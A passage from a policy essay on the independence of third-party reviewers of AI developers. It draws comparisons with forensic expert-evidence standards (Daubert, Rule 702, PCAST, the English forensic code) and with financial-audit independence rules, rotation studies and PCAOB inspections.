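On this view, a rule barring everyone with a friend or former colleague at a developer would exclude most competent reviewers. Those left would depend on the developer to explain its own evidence, and they may be easier to mislead than experts with personal ties.

The argument supports only a much weaker conclusion than "anyone qualified will do," because a person with ties to one developer can still review another. Suppose there are 300 qualified reviewers, 60% of whom have a close tie to at least one developer, but only 20% of whom have a close tie to any particular one. Banning everyone with a tie leaves 120 people. Excluding people only from reviews of companies they have ties to leaves 240 for each review. The real figures may be worse, particularly if most of the ties are to the same company, but a reviewing organization could find out by asking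 its staff.

Not every part of a review needs rare skills. Someone with no background in machine learning can check whether a company ran a test on the date it promised, or whether its public report matches its internal one. But judging whether a model has hidden a dangerous ability takes a specialist. A review team could give the specialist's reasoning to colleagues with no ties to the company, who would decide whether it supports the published conclusion.

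The supply of experts can also grow. NTIA favours more federal support for independent auditing, including funding for education and research and more government hiring. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has stressed repeatable tests as well as expertise and access, according to EconoTimes. If a second team can repeat a test and get the same result, readers have less reason to worry about the first team's personal ties.

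*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* separates conflicts of interest from the need for skill and information, and proposes nine criteria for choosing who should develop an evaluation. This approach is more useful than ranking reviewers on a single scale of independence. METR has no fee to lose but has social ties to the companies it reviews. Accenture can bring in people from outside that social circle, but it sells services built on Claude. If both reviewed Anthropic, the same tie would be less likely to bias every review, but both would still need Anthropic's permission to continue.

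## Forensic reliability standards and what they control

Courts have long relied on experts whom one side has chosen and paid, so they have had to work out when to trust those experts. Their rules, and the quality standards that forensic laboratories follow, separately address whether the method works, whether the expert applied it properly, whether the expert is competent, what the expert knew about the case, to whom the expert owes a duty, and who can challenge the result.

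An expert can be competent but still exposed to bias. For example, a toxicologist might run an excellent blood test just after a detective has mentioned which drug the suspect is supposed to have taken.

### The method

In US federal courts, the judge decides whether a jury may hear an expert. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested five things a judge might consider about a scientific method, now known as the Daubert factors:

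- whether scientists can test it, and have done so
- whether other scientists have reviewed it and journals have published it
- how often it gives wrong answers
- whether standards govern its use
- whether the relevant scientists generally accept it

These factors are a guide, and a judge may admit a method that does poorly on some of them.

The binding test is Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, whose current text took effect in December 2023 (Trial Magazine, 2025). The side calling the expert must show that four things are more likely than not: the expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury, the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, it comes from reliable principles and methods, and the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

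In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel that advised Barack Obama, tried to give the vague word "reliable" a precise meaning for methods that match traces from a crime scene to a suspect, such as fingerprints, bitemarks and marks on bullets. PCAST said a method has "foundational validity" if studies have shown it to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate, with a measured error rate low enough for its intended use. If the method depends on human judgment, researchers must give many examiners many problems with known answers and count the mistakes. PCAST insisted that experience, accreditation and codes of ethics are no substitute for this evidence.

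In a fingerprint study that the FBI Laboratory published in 2011, for example, examiners reached a definite conclusion on 3,628 pairs of prints from different people and wrongly declared a match on 6 of them, or 1 in 604. With so few errors, chance strongly affects the observed rate, so PCAST also calculated how high the true rate could plausibly be. If the true rate were 1 in 306, the study would be expected to produce about 12 errors, with only a 5% chance of 6 or fewer. PCAST thought jurors should hear the more cautious figure of 1 in 306.

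A study by another crime laboratory found a much higher false match rate of 1 in 24, which could plausibly be as high as 1 in 18. For every 10,000 conclusions about prints from different people, the FBI study implies between 17 and 33 false matches, and the other study implies between 417 and 556.

PCAST accepted fingerprint comparison as foundationally valid despite this range. It did not accept firearms comparison, which had only one well-designed study, or bitemark comparison, which had none. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2025) reports a later FBI fingerprint test. The test gave 156 examiners 100 pairs of images each (To and Cuellar, 2026, *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*). The false-match rate was 0.29%, or about 1 in 345, close to PCAST's cautious figure for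 the earlier FBI study.

England and Wales also regulate how a laboratory tests its own methods. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2025) is a code of practice that laboratories must follow by law. They must set the pass mark before validating a method. If the method fails, they must abandon it, or amend it and reconsider which tests to repeat. The code also warns them about reusing test samples, because they could tune the method to those samples. Without such rules, a laboratory could keep adjusting and retesting a method until it passed, much as a client could keep hiring reviewers until one gave the opinion it wanted.

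### Its application to the case

PCAST uses "validity as applied" to mean that an expert used a valid method properly. The expert must have shown an ability to use the method, must have followed it in the case at hand, and must not claim more than the evidence supports. If a method produces false matches 1 time in 50, an examiner who uses it flawlessly but tells the jury that the match is certain fails the last requirement.

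The 2023 amendment to Rule 702 addresses this kind of overstatement. It replaced the requirement that the expert has reliably applied the method with a requirement that the expert's opinion reflects a reliable application of it. PCAST helped start the amendment process. Daniel Capra, who worked on the rules for the judiciary's advisory committee, recounts in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* that PCAST's co-chair, Eric Lander, asked the committee to write a note giving guidance on forensic testimony. When Capra explained that the committee could publish such a note only alongside a rule change, Lander asked whether it could "change a comma" as an excuse to write one.

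The amendment's other purpose was to get judges to apply the rule they already had. Rule 702 had contained the reliability requirements since 2000, and the side calling the expert already had to show that the testimony more likely than not met them. Many judges instead let the expert testify and left the jury to decide whether the testimony was reliable. The Federalist Society's *A Brief Guide to the 2023 Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* cites a memorandum by the committee's chair, Patrick Schiltz, which suggests this happened because the standard of proof took some effort to find. The relevant rule didn't state it, and *Daubert* mentioned it only in a footnote. According to Open Casebook, the committee voted unanimously to publish a proposal that put the standard into the text of Rule 702.

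For over two decades, many federal judges misapplied the main American rule on expert reliability. Clearer wording removes one excuse for this, but a judge who doesn't understand a method may still prefer to let the jury decide whether it is reliable.

PCAST's scientific advice had even less effect on what juries heard. PCAST recommended that prosecutors stop offering, and judges stop admitting, evidence from methods without foundational validity, even if, as the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) put it, that meant overruling precedent. The Justice Department declined to adopt the recommendation.

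### The examiner's competence

Under Rule 702, knowledge, skill, experience, training or education can qualify someone as an expert. This is a low bar, because someone with decades of experience can have made the same mistake throughout. The English code also requires laboratories to document and regularly test each expert's competence, for example with proficiency tests as complex as real casework.

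Examiners may take more care when they know they are being tested. In a press release, the Houston Forensic Science Center (2016) said that analysts in every American crime laboratory knew when they were taking a proficiency test. Houston's laboratory, which is independent of the police, began sending its own staff fake cases in 2015.

The laboratory's quality division makes up evidence and paperwork that look like a routine request and adds them to the normal workload. The deception depends on case managers, who, as *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* explains, stand between the analysts and whoever requests a test. Analysts therefore don't expect to speak to a detective and won't notice that a made-up case doesn't have one.

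*Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 fake cases that Houston's firearms examiners completed between December 2015 and June 2021. The examiners made 570 determinations, and the laboratory judged none of them unsatisfactory. But the examiners answered "inconclusive" on 40.3% of the comparisons that had a definite right answer. Some of the evidence was poor, and examiners should say when they are unsure. Still, when a test accepts "inconclusive" as satisfactory, the absence of failures is much weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems.

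Houston's fingerprint examiners made no false matches in a similar programme, though they made other kinds of error. The summary from CSAFE (2025), a university centre for forensic statistics, covers 376 prints in 144 fake cases, and CSAFE elsewhere gives the period as two and a half years. Even if all 376 prints had offered a chance to make a false match, finding none would be compatible with a true false-match rate as high as about 1 in 125, more than twice PCAST's cautious figure from the FBI study. Blind testing at this scale can therefore catch a bad examiner but can't confirm a very low error rate.

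The programme was not designed to measure an allegiance effect, but a laboratory could adapt it to do so by sending examiners matching pairs of fake cases, one apparently from the prosecution and one apparently from the defence. This would apply the central idea of the 2013 experiment by Murrie's team to normal working conditions.

### What the examiner knew

After bombs killed 193 people on Madrid's trains in 2004, an FBI examiner said with "100 percent certainty" that a fingerprint from the investigation belonged to Brandon Mayfield, an American living in Oregon. Spanish authorities could not confirm the match, which was wrong. The examiner had marked seven features on the crime-scene print before looking at Mayfield's, and then reinterpreted five of them to fit Mayfield's print better. PCAST calls this circular reasoning and cites work by FBI scientists that found that, after seeing a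 print that appeared to match, examiners often changed the features they had already marked.

Laboratories can prevent some of this by controlling the order in which an examiner sees things. The FBI Laboratory now makes examiners finish and document their analysis of the crime-scene print before they look at a suspect's. The same approach works for case details. An examiner might first decide whether a stain is blood, then learn where police found it, and only later what the suspect said about it. If a late detail changes the conclusion, reviewers can see in the record when that happened.

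Under the English code, experts should guard against seeing information irrelevant to their task, such as a suspect's previous convictions or investigators' reasons for suspecting that person. A laboratory that identifies a risk of bias should withhold such information until the examiner has finished the stages it might influence.

A third procedure is the blind check, in which a second examiner repeats the work without knowing the first one's answer. The English code requires one if a finding rests on the examiner's experience rather than objective data, or if the check is the only substantial quality control on that finding. PCAST found that second examiners in many American fingerprint units knew the first examiner's conclusion when they verified a match.

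The best-known experiment on whether context changes conclusions was very small. In 2006, Itiel Dror and colleagues gave each of five experienced fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had matched in a real case about five years earlier. They told the examiners that these were the prints from the Mayfield error. Only one examiner still declared a match, while three decided the prints came from different people and one couldn't decide.

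The experiment shows that a strong suggestion can reverse an expert's judgment, but not how often ordinary case details do so. It also had no comparison group, and examiners sometimes change their minds on a second look without prompting. Withholding irrelevant details is still sensible because it takes little effort and examiners don't need them. But the evidence that context can bias examiners is much stronger than the evidence that laboratories with blinding procedures make fewer mistakes.

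Hiding the client's identity would be the most direct protection against the allegiance effect, because an expert who doesn't know which side is paying can't favour it. Houston's case managers make this possible in principle for experts who examine bullets and blood samples. It's much harder when the expert has to interview a defendant, negotiate for documents or decide with the client what to examine. Under the English code, experts who evaluate evidence should discuss the issues with whoever commissioned the work and, where applicable, with the other side's representatives.

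### The duty to the court

English law deals with the client's influence by putting the expert's duty to the court first. In criminal cases, the rule titled *Expert's duty to the court* requires experts to help the court by giving objective and unbiased opinions. This duty "overrides any obligation" to whoever instructs or pays them. *The Criminal Procedure Rules 2025* (2025), now in force, contain the same duty. The judge Sir Peter Gross notes that civil and family courts have equivalent rules, and that judges had set out similar duties in a 1993 shipping case.

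Experts must sign a declaration that they understand this duty and that their fee does not depend on the outcome. They must also disclose facts that could damage their credibility. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Fourth Amendment to the Criminal Practice Directions 2023* (2025) extended this requirement to past adverse findings by a regulator or professional body, even if the expert has since resolved the problem.

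ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for testing laboratories, and the English code requires accreditation to it for much forensic work. Under the standard, a laboratory must not let commercial, financial or other pressures compromise its impartiality. It must keep looking for risks to its impartiality, including those from its finances and contracts, and show how it removes or reduces any it finds. The English code adds that no reward to an examiner may depend on the outcome of a case. Its list of threats to impartiality includes a close financial relationship with an affected party and a request to disregard findings or limit what the court learns.

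These rules give an honest expert grounds to resist pressure from a lawyer, and they make it easier to punish an expert who deliberately favors the paying side. They can do little about bias that the expert doesn't notice. Most of the experts in Murrie's experiment thought themselves relatively free of allegiance, and could presumably have signed the English declaration in good faith. Bias is sometimes visible to others, as in *Cannestra v McLaren Automotive Events* (2025), where an English judge found that one party's expert had been partial and had acted as an advocate.

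An expert also has to know that the duty exists. The Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches, using data from a faulty computer system called Horizon. In some cases it relied on evidence from an engineer at Fujitsu, the system's supplier. The barrister Duncan Atkinson concluded in *Expert Report Volume 1A*, written for the public inquiry into the scandal, that courts had certainly recognised experts' duties by 2005 or 2006. He found it less clear that the party instructing an expert had a duty to explain them. A rule is weak if it relies on clients to tell their own experts about a duty that overrides the one they owe the client.

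### Joint and court-appointed experts

In English civil cases, a judge can also change who hires the expert by ordering the two sides to share a single joint expert. Both sides may send the expert instructions but must show them to each other, and they normally share responsibility for the fee. Neither side can then offer the expert a reward for favouring it. In criminal cases, the judge can order this only for defendants tried together, so the prosecution and defence still hire their own experts.

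American federal judges can appoint an expert under Rule 706. The judge chooses the person and sets the fee, which public funds cover in criminal cases and the parties usually cover in civil ones. Either side may cross-examine the expert. Judges rarely use this power. In a survey the Federal Judicial Center published in 1993, only about a fifth of federal trial judges had ever appointed an expert under the rule.

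These are the strongest protections against sponsor bias in the forensic rules, because they act on selection, payment and allegiance together. Their main drawback is that the court loses a second opinion, so a single expert with an unusual view may seem to speak for the whole field. A judge could reduce this risk by letting each side hire an adviser to criticise the joint expert's report, though this would bring back some of the expense and partisanship.

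When the parties jointly appoint an expert, they also still decide which questions the expert answers, unless the judge takes over that decision. If both sides want to avoid an issue, the expert may never examine it.

In 2011 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, proposed a broader package that included a statutory reliability test, a codified requirement of impartiality and changes to the use of court-appointed experts. *Expert Evidence in Criminal Proceedings* notes that the Commission did not expect these changes to solve the problem on their own and also wanted better training, proper regulation of experts and more critical judges. The government did not enact the reliability test, though judges later adopted much of its content as guidance.

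### What the client still controls

Most forensic standards cover the method and the examiner, and leave the client's powers largely intact. The English code states that it "does not seek to govern how commercial arrangements are entered into." Rule 702 does not mention payment. American law comes closest in an official note from 2000, which suggests that judges consider whether an expert's opinion grew out of independent research or was prepared for the lawsuit.

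| The client's power | What the rules do about it | What the client can usually still do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the expert | A court may order a joint expert or appoint its own | Consult several experts and call the most helpful |
| Paying | English experts declare that their fee does not depend on the result | Decide who gets the next case |
| Framing the question | The English code requires experts to make limits on scope clear to the courts | Ask a narrow question |
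| Supplying evidence | Rule 702 requires sufficient facts, and English experts must record requests for important evidence and the response | Refuse a request, on the record |
| Releasing the report | Prosecutors must disclose evidence that helps the defence | Keep an unhelpful report private, if the client is the defence |

The English requirements on scope and missing evidence are among the most useful rules in this table. If an expert asks for a second sample and the client refuses, the expert must record both the request and the refusal. The court may never see the sample, but anyone who reads the file will know it exists.

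Passing the reliability tests does not rule out sponsor bias. A judge applying Rule 702 could easily have admitted testimony from either group in Murrie's experiment, even though each group's scores leaned toward its own side. An error rate from a black-box study can also miss this bias. If no participant has a client, the study measures ordinary mistakes but not the extra ones that working for one side might cause.

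Defenders of the current rules reply that cross-examination fills this gap. In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court relied on vigorous cross-examination and contrary evidence to expose weak testimony that a judge had admitted. An opposing lawyer can ask about the expert's fee, how often the expert works for the same side, and what the client left out of the instructions.

Asking experts about their fees during cross-examination has limited value. Both sides usually pay their experts, so knowing that one took a fee doesn't help a jury decide which to believe, and an expert who is unaware of a bias can sincerely deny it. Cross-examination also requires a trial, and most American criminal convictions come from guilty pleas.

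Cross-examination also has a poor record with bad science. In 2012, the Justice Department and the FBI began reviewing old cases in which FBI examiners had compared hairs under a microscope. PCAST reports that the reviewers initially found scientifically invalid testimony in more than 95% of the cases in which prosecutors had used an examiner's testimony against a defendant at trial. Those defendants had the right to cross-examine the examiners. The figure doesn't show how often a lawyer objected or how many defendants were innocent, but the FBI's examiners went on giving such testimony for years. If cross-examination did not stop errors that reviewers could later find in a transcript, it probably won't reliably catch a slight bias in an expert's judgment.

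Cross-examination controls scope better than reliability standards do. An opposing lawyer can ask why the expert tested one bullet and not another, and the defence can ask the prosecutor or the court to let its own expert test the other one. This requires an opposing party with access to the evidence, and there usually isn't one when an AI developer commissions a review.

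## Independence rules in financial auditing and the evidence on them

Listed companies must have an outside auditor check their accounts every year, and each company chooses and pays its own. Nobody cross-examines the auditor, and the investors and lenders who rely on its opinion have little say over its work. A reviewer hired by an AI developer is in much the same position. But financial auditors work under far more rules, and researchers have had decades to study whether those rules help.

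Many of the US independence rules date from the collapse of Enron, an energy company that had kept large debts out of its accounts. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million for the Enron audit and $27 million for other work for the company. The fees don't prove that money swayed Andersen's judgment, but objecting to Enron's accounting would have put about $52 million a year at risk. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and Andersen admitted that its staff had destroyed documents about the audit. The Supreme Court overturned Andersen's conviction in 2005, but the firm had already collapsed. Congress responded to Enron's collapse with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, *Public Law 107–204* (2002).

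### Shares, loans and side services

Under the general test in the SEC's Rule 2-01 (2021), an auditor is not independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the auditor could not judge impartially. The SEC considers whether a relationship gives the auditor and the client a shared or conflicting interest, leaves the auditor checking its own work, or makes it act as the client's management or advocate.

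The test covers appearances because accurate financial statements are of little use if the public doesn't trust them. When the SEC amended the rule in 2020, it quoted the Supreme Court's 1984 statement that "the public must also perceive them as being accurate."

The rule then bans specific ties. The audit firm, the staff connected with the audit and their immediate families cannot own the client's shares directly. Someone who inherits shares has 30 days to dispose of them. If the client is a bank, an auditor cannot carry a credit card balance of more than $10,000 with it. Rules this precise prohibit some harmless ties, but they avoid arguments about whether a small holding could have affected an auditor's judgment.

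Section 201 of Sarbanes-Oxley bans auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. The banned services include bookkeeping, valuations, the design of financial computer systems, outsourced internal audit, recruitment and legal work. An auditor that had valued a client's factory, for example, would later have to check its own valuation. Section 202 lets auditors sell other services, such as tax advice, if the client's audit committee approves them in advance.

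The European Union's Regulation 537/2014 has its own list of banned non-audit services and caps the fees for permitted ones. Once an auditor has sold permitted services to a company for three years in a row, its fees for them in the following year cannot exceed 70% of its average audit fee over those three years. A company that paid an average of €10 million a year for its audit could then spend at most €7 million on non-audit services from its auditor. By comparison, Andersen's non-audit fees from Enron in 2000 were 108% of its audit fee.

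The EU also limits an auditor's dependence on one client. If a listed company supplies more than 15% of an audit firm's total fees for three years running, the firm must discuss the threat with the company's audit committee. If this continues, the committee must decide whether the firm can stay, for two more years at most. This rule guards against a small firm's dependence on one big client, but it would not have applied to Andersen, because Enron supplied only about 0.6% of its worldwide revenue of around $9 billion. Enron mattered far more to Andersen's Houston office and to the partners who ran the audit.

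### Time limits

Auditors may grow too close to a client over many years, or be lenient with a company they hope to join. Both the US and the EU therefore limit how long a partner can lead a client's audit and how soon an auditor can take a senior job with the client. The EU also requires companies to change audit firms periodically.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Lead audit partner | 5 years, then 5 years off | 7 years, then 3 years off |
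| Moving to a senior finance job at the client | About 1 year's wait for members of the audit team | 2 years' wait for a key audit partner |
| Audit firm | No limit | 10 years, then 4 years off |

EU countries can extend the ten-year limit to 20 years if the company puts the audit out to public tender, or to 24 if it has two auditors working jointly.

A new partner has less reason to defend old judgments, and colleagues can pass on what the firm knows about the client. Changing firms gives a more independent second look, but the new firm has to learn the business from scratch. In the US, it is unlawful for an auditor to breach the limits on partners and job moves, under the rule reproduced in Counsel Stack's *17 C.F.R. § 240.10a-2*.

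### Appointment, pressure and departure

Section 301 of Sarbanes-Oxley makes the board's audit committee directly responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor. Its members must be independent directors, who can take no fee from the company except for their board work. This keeps the formal decision away from the managers whose accounts the auditor checks. In the EU, when a company changes auditor, the audit committee normally has to recommend at least two candidates and explain which it prefers.

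Managers may still have the most influence over hiring and firing auditors. Some of the 30 auditors interviewed for *Corporate Governance in the Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Era* (Cohen, Krishnamoorthy and Wright, 2010) still saw management as the driving force behind these decisions. Thirty interviews are too few to establish how common this is, but managers know the auditor's daily work much better than directors who meet a few times a year.

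Section 303 bans a company's officers and directors from coercing, manipulating or misleading an auditor in order to make the accounts misleading. The SEC's examples of improper influence include threatening to cancel the auditor's contract and trying to get a partner removed for objecting to the company's accounting. A company can replace an auditor for many legitimate reasons, so an outsider would struggle to prove that a particular replacement was a punishment.

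A listed company must announce its auditor's resignation or dismissal within four business days. The announcement must describe any disagreements over accounting during the past two years, and the former auditor writes a public letter stating whether it accepts the company's description. The company may also have to disclose that, before hiring the new auditor, it consulted that auditor about a disputed transaction or its likely audit opinion. These rules make opinion shopping riskier, but readers learn about a dispute only if the company or the former auditor admits it.

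### Inspection by a public board

Sarbanes-Oxley also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that sets auditing standards and inspects audit firms. It inspects the largest firms every year and the rest at least once every three years. The inspectors choose which audits to examine, so neither the firm nor its client can steer them to the best work. The board publishes a report on every inspection, but any criticism of a firm's quality controls stays unpublished if the firm fixes the problem within 12 months.

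Audit firms and their clients cannot punish the board by withholding money, because U.S. federal law requires listed companies to pay it a fee in proportion to their market value. A company worth 1% of the market pays 1% of the total charged to listed companies, whatever the inspectors conclude about its auditor.

This protects the PCAOB from the industry but not from politics. The SEC appoints its members and must approve its rules and budget. The original law let the SEC remove a member only for misconduct or failure to enforce the rules, but the Supreme Court struck down that restriction in 2010.

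The SEC has since used these powers heavily. Under the Trump administration, it replaced all but one of the board's members, according to George Kramer, a PCAOB lawyer for 12 years, in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). The House of Representatives had also passed a bill in 2025 that would have abolished the board, but the Senate removed that part. The SEC cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4% to $362 million and the chair's pay by 52%, according to CFO Dive. The board has approved a budget of $350 million for 2027 (Umesh, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, 2026). That is about 12% less than its 2025 budget, and the SEC must still approve it.

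The PCAOB is also changing its inspections. According to CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections*, its chair, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspectors to concentrate on each firm's quality-control system and use individual audits mainly to check how that system works in practice. This might catch problems that affect hundreds of audits at once. But the public may learn less from the new inspections, even if they work better, because criticisms of quality controls can stay secret.

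A new quality-control standard for audit firms takes effect on 15 December 2026. In September, the PCAOB (2026) voted to loosen it, subject to SEC approval. The changes would drop the requirement that the largest firms have an external quality-control function. Firms that find a fault in one audit would also have to check for the same fault in others less often. The board expects the changes to cut costs without weakening investor protection.

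Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, reported in August that the PCAOB also planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate within weeks.

The independence rules are under review. The SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, wants to update the staff guidance, align the PCAOB's rules with the SEC's, and then perhaps revise the SEC's own. The Center for Audit Quality's *Conversation with SEC Leaders* (2026) reports that he expects no proposal to change the SEC's rules before 2027. Ho's *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules* reports that he denies the SEC plans to weaken them. Private equity investment in accounting firms is one good reason for a review, because it creates ties that the older rules didn't anticipate.

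### What an auditor must examine

A company cannot choose which parts of its accounts an auditor will examine, so it cannot leave out an awkward subsidiary or the last three months of the year. Auditing standards require enough evidence for an opinion on the accounts as a whole, including every item large enough to matter to readers. Auditors test samples that they choose themselves.

A scope limitation is a restriction that keeps an auditor from getting evidence it needs. The auditor must report it. If the gap affects only part of the accounts, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts except for that part. If the gap could undermine the accounts as a whole, the auditor declines to give an opinion, which is called a disclaimer. Under US standards, an auditor should ordinarily disclaim if the client imposed a significant restriction.

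Suppose a company reports assets of £200 million and a pre-tax profit of £15 million. It hired its auditor in February, too late to watch the December stock count, and the auditor can't find another way to confirm that £6 million of stock existed. A qualified opinion might read:

> We did not observe the stock count on 31 December and could not confirm the £6 million of stock in the accounts by other means. Except for the possible effects of this matter, in our opinion the accounts give a true and fair view of the company's finances.

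Overstating year-end stock raises profit by the same amount, so if none of the stock existed, the profit would fall to £9 million.

Now suppose the managers also stop the auditor from contacting the banks that supposedly hold £120 million of the company's cash. The opinion would change completely:

> Management did not allow us to confirm £120 million of cash with the company's banks. We could not obtain enough evidence for an audit opinion, so we do not express one on these accounts.

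The SEC generally does not accept either kind of report from a listed company. Managers who block the auditor therefore risk having no valid accounts to file, and the company can lose its stock exchange listing as a result. OpenAI faced no comparable penalty for keeping its safeguards out of the Hugging Face investigation. No rule required a wider review or made any benefit conditional on one.

Companies can still commission narrower work from accountants. In an engagement called "agreed-upon procedures," the client and the accountant agree on specific tests, and the accountant reports the results without giving an opinion. The separate name matters because readers can tell from it that the client helped choose the tests. Many reviews of AI developers are closer to these engagements than to financial audits.

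Governments can narrow an audit's scope too. In May 2026, the SEC proposed exempting most listed companies from outside tests of the internal controls meant to prevent errors and fraud in their accounts, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Proposes Scaling Back Auditor Testing of Fraud Safeguards* (2026). The exemption would cover 80% of listed companies, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). These companies would still need audits of their accounts, and their managers would still have to assess the controls.

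### Side fees and the quality of audits

American companies began disclosing what they paid their auditors for services other than auditing under rules that the SEC adopted in November 2000. Researchers could then test whether auditors who received larger fees for those services were more lenient.

*The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) examined the first fee disclosures from about 3,000 companies and looked for unusual accruals, which are parts of reported profit that rest on accounting judgments and differ from what a statistical model predicts. Companies where nonaudit services made up a larger share of the auditor's fees had larger unusual accruals and were more likely to just meet or beat analysts' profit forecasts. Both can be signs that managers have manipulated the figures.

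Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) re-examined this result in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?* They adjusted the accruals for each company's performance, because fast-growing or struggling companies can have unusual accruals without manipulating their earnings. They then found no link between side fees and accruals that raised profits.

Other studies used outcomes that depend less on a model of normal profits. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) examined 1,158 financially distressed companies and found that auditors with larger side fees were about as likely as others to warn that a company might not survive. *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) examined companies that later had to correct their accounts. Companies that bought more tax services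 from their auditor had fewer corrections, perhaps because the tax work taught the auditor more about the business, but larger fees for a mixed category of other services were associated with more corrections.

The evidence therefore shows neither that side fees generally corrupt audits nor that they are harmless. It can't rule out harm because companies choose how much other work to buy from their auditors, and those that buy a lot may differ from the rest in ways researchers can't measure. The studies also compare auditors who all depend on their clients for the audit fee, so if that fee already makes them lenient, a side fee may change little.

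### How Lennox detected opinion shopping

Lennox (2000), in *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?*, argued that the report a company gets after changing auditors should be compared with the one it would have received from its old auditor. Earlier studies had found that companies which changed auditors after a bad report usually got another bad report, which seemed to show that opinion shopping failed. But a struggling company may expect a bad report from any auditor, so a second bad report doesn't show that changing auditors made no difference.

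Suppose a company has a 70% chance of a bad report from its present auditor and a 60% chance from a new one. If many such companies switch, most will get bad reports again, but switching will have spared one in ten of them a bad report. Another company might have a 20% chance of a bad report if it stays and a 35% chance if it switches, so it can shop for a better report by keeping its present auditor.

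Lennox estimated what report listed UK companies would have received if they had kept their auditor and if they had changed, since only one of the two can be observed. His statistical model predicted each company's report from its finances, its previous report and whether it had changed auditor. Companies tended to make the choice that gave them the lower predicted chance of a bad report, and Lennox concluded that they would have received bad reports more often if they had done the opposite.

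The result depends on the model correctly predicting audit reports that were never written, and the data come from companies that operated before today's rules. But DeFond and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from auditor changes in the United States. Lennox's argument also reveals a gap in the disclosure rules, which require a company to announce a change of auditor but not a decision to keep a lenient one.

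### Rotation studies

Long before the EU rule, Italy made listed companies change audit firms after nine years. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, compared audits at different points in this cycle. Outgoing firms charged 7% more than normal in their last year. New firms charged 16% less than normal in their first year, although they worked 17% more hours. They later charged enough extra to more than recover the discount. The quality of reported earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than in later years.

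Spain also had a rotation rule, but repealed it in 1995 before it forced companies to change audit firms. Ruiz-Barbadillo, Gómez-Aguilar and Carrera (2009), in *Does Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation Enhance Auditor Independence?*, compared audit reports on struggling companies before and after the repeal. They found no evidence that auditors were more willing to warn that a company might not survive while the rule was in force.

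Rotating only the partner looks more promising. Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans (2017), in *U.S. Audit Partner Rotations*, found that errors in new accounts were about as common after a change of partner as before. But companies became more likely to discover and announce errors in their old accounts, as one would expect if the new partner took a fresh look at the predecessor's work.

The rotation studies mostly measure average audit quality, but changing firms may matter most in the rare case where the old auditor has missed or tolerated a large fraud. A study of ordinary companies could easily miss that benefit. Still, the costs measured in Italy are a reason to doubt that changing firms more often would always improve audits.

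### Whether inspections improve audits

Some countries long refused to let the PCAOB inspect their audit firms, even those with clients listed in the US. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux 2016) compares auditors of foreign companies listed in the US by whether the PCAOB could inspect them. Auditors open to inspection issued more warnings that a client might not survive and reported more weaknesses in internal controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. Lamoreaux found no such differences before inspections began, which makes it less likely that the countries allowing inspections already had better auditors.

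Inspections may also drive out bad audit firms. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality*, counted more than 600 small auditors that left the market after Sarbanes-Oxley. Those that left had worse records than those that stayed, and their former clients were more likely to get a warning from the next auditor that they might not survive. The Act changed many things at once, so inspections may be only part of the cause.

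The PCAOB has reported a falling rate of serious deficiencies in its inspections of the four largest US firms. It found them in 26% of the audits it examined in 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. At Ernst & Young (EY), the rate fell from 37% to 5% in two years. Such a deficiency means that the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion, though the accounts may still have been correct.

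Kramer suspects the PCAOB or the SEC may have softened the latest reports. The firms see drafts and can ask the board to change them, all in secret. In 2025, all four final reports had the same date, but in 2026 the dates ranged from 21 May to 22 July, and EY's was last. Kramer thinks a successful challenge by one or more firms could explain the delay. He also notes that the PCAOB's chair and the SEC's chief accountant both used to work for EY, and asks whether they stayed out of decisions about it. He admits this is speculation.

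Kramer calculates a 1 in 14,000 chance that luck alone explains the fall from 20% to 8%. The calculation treats the inspected audits as random samples, but Logothetis himself describes the board's selection as "a non-statistical sample." If inspectors picked easier audits in 2025, the rate could have fallen even if auditing had not improved and nobody had interfered with the reports.

*Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the board's staff found continued improvement in 2025 across a broad range of firms. Improvement across many firms makes an explanation specific to EY less likely, but the finding comes from the PCAOB, whose own leniency is in question. Publishing the drafts alongside the final reports would help settle the question.

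An accurate report does little if nobody acts on it. PCAOB chair Jim Logothetis said he had been told that audit committees had "tuned out" the board, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair Jim Logothetis addresses the board's credibility problem*.

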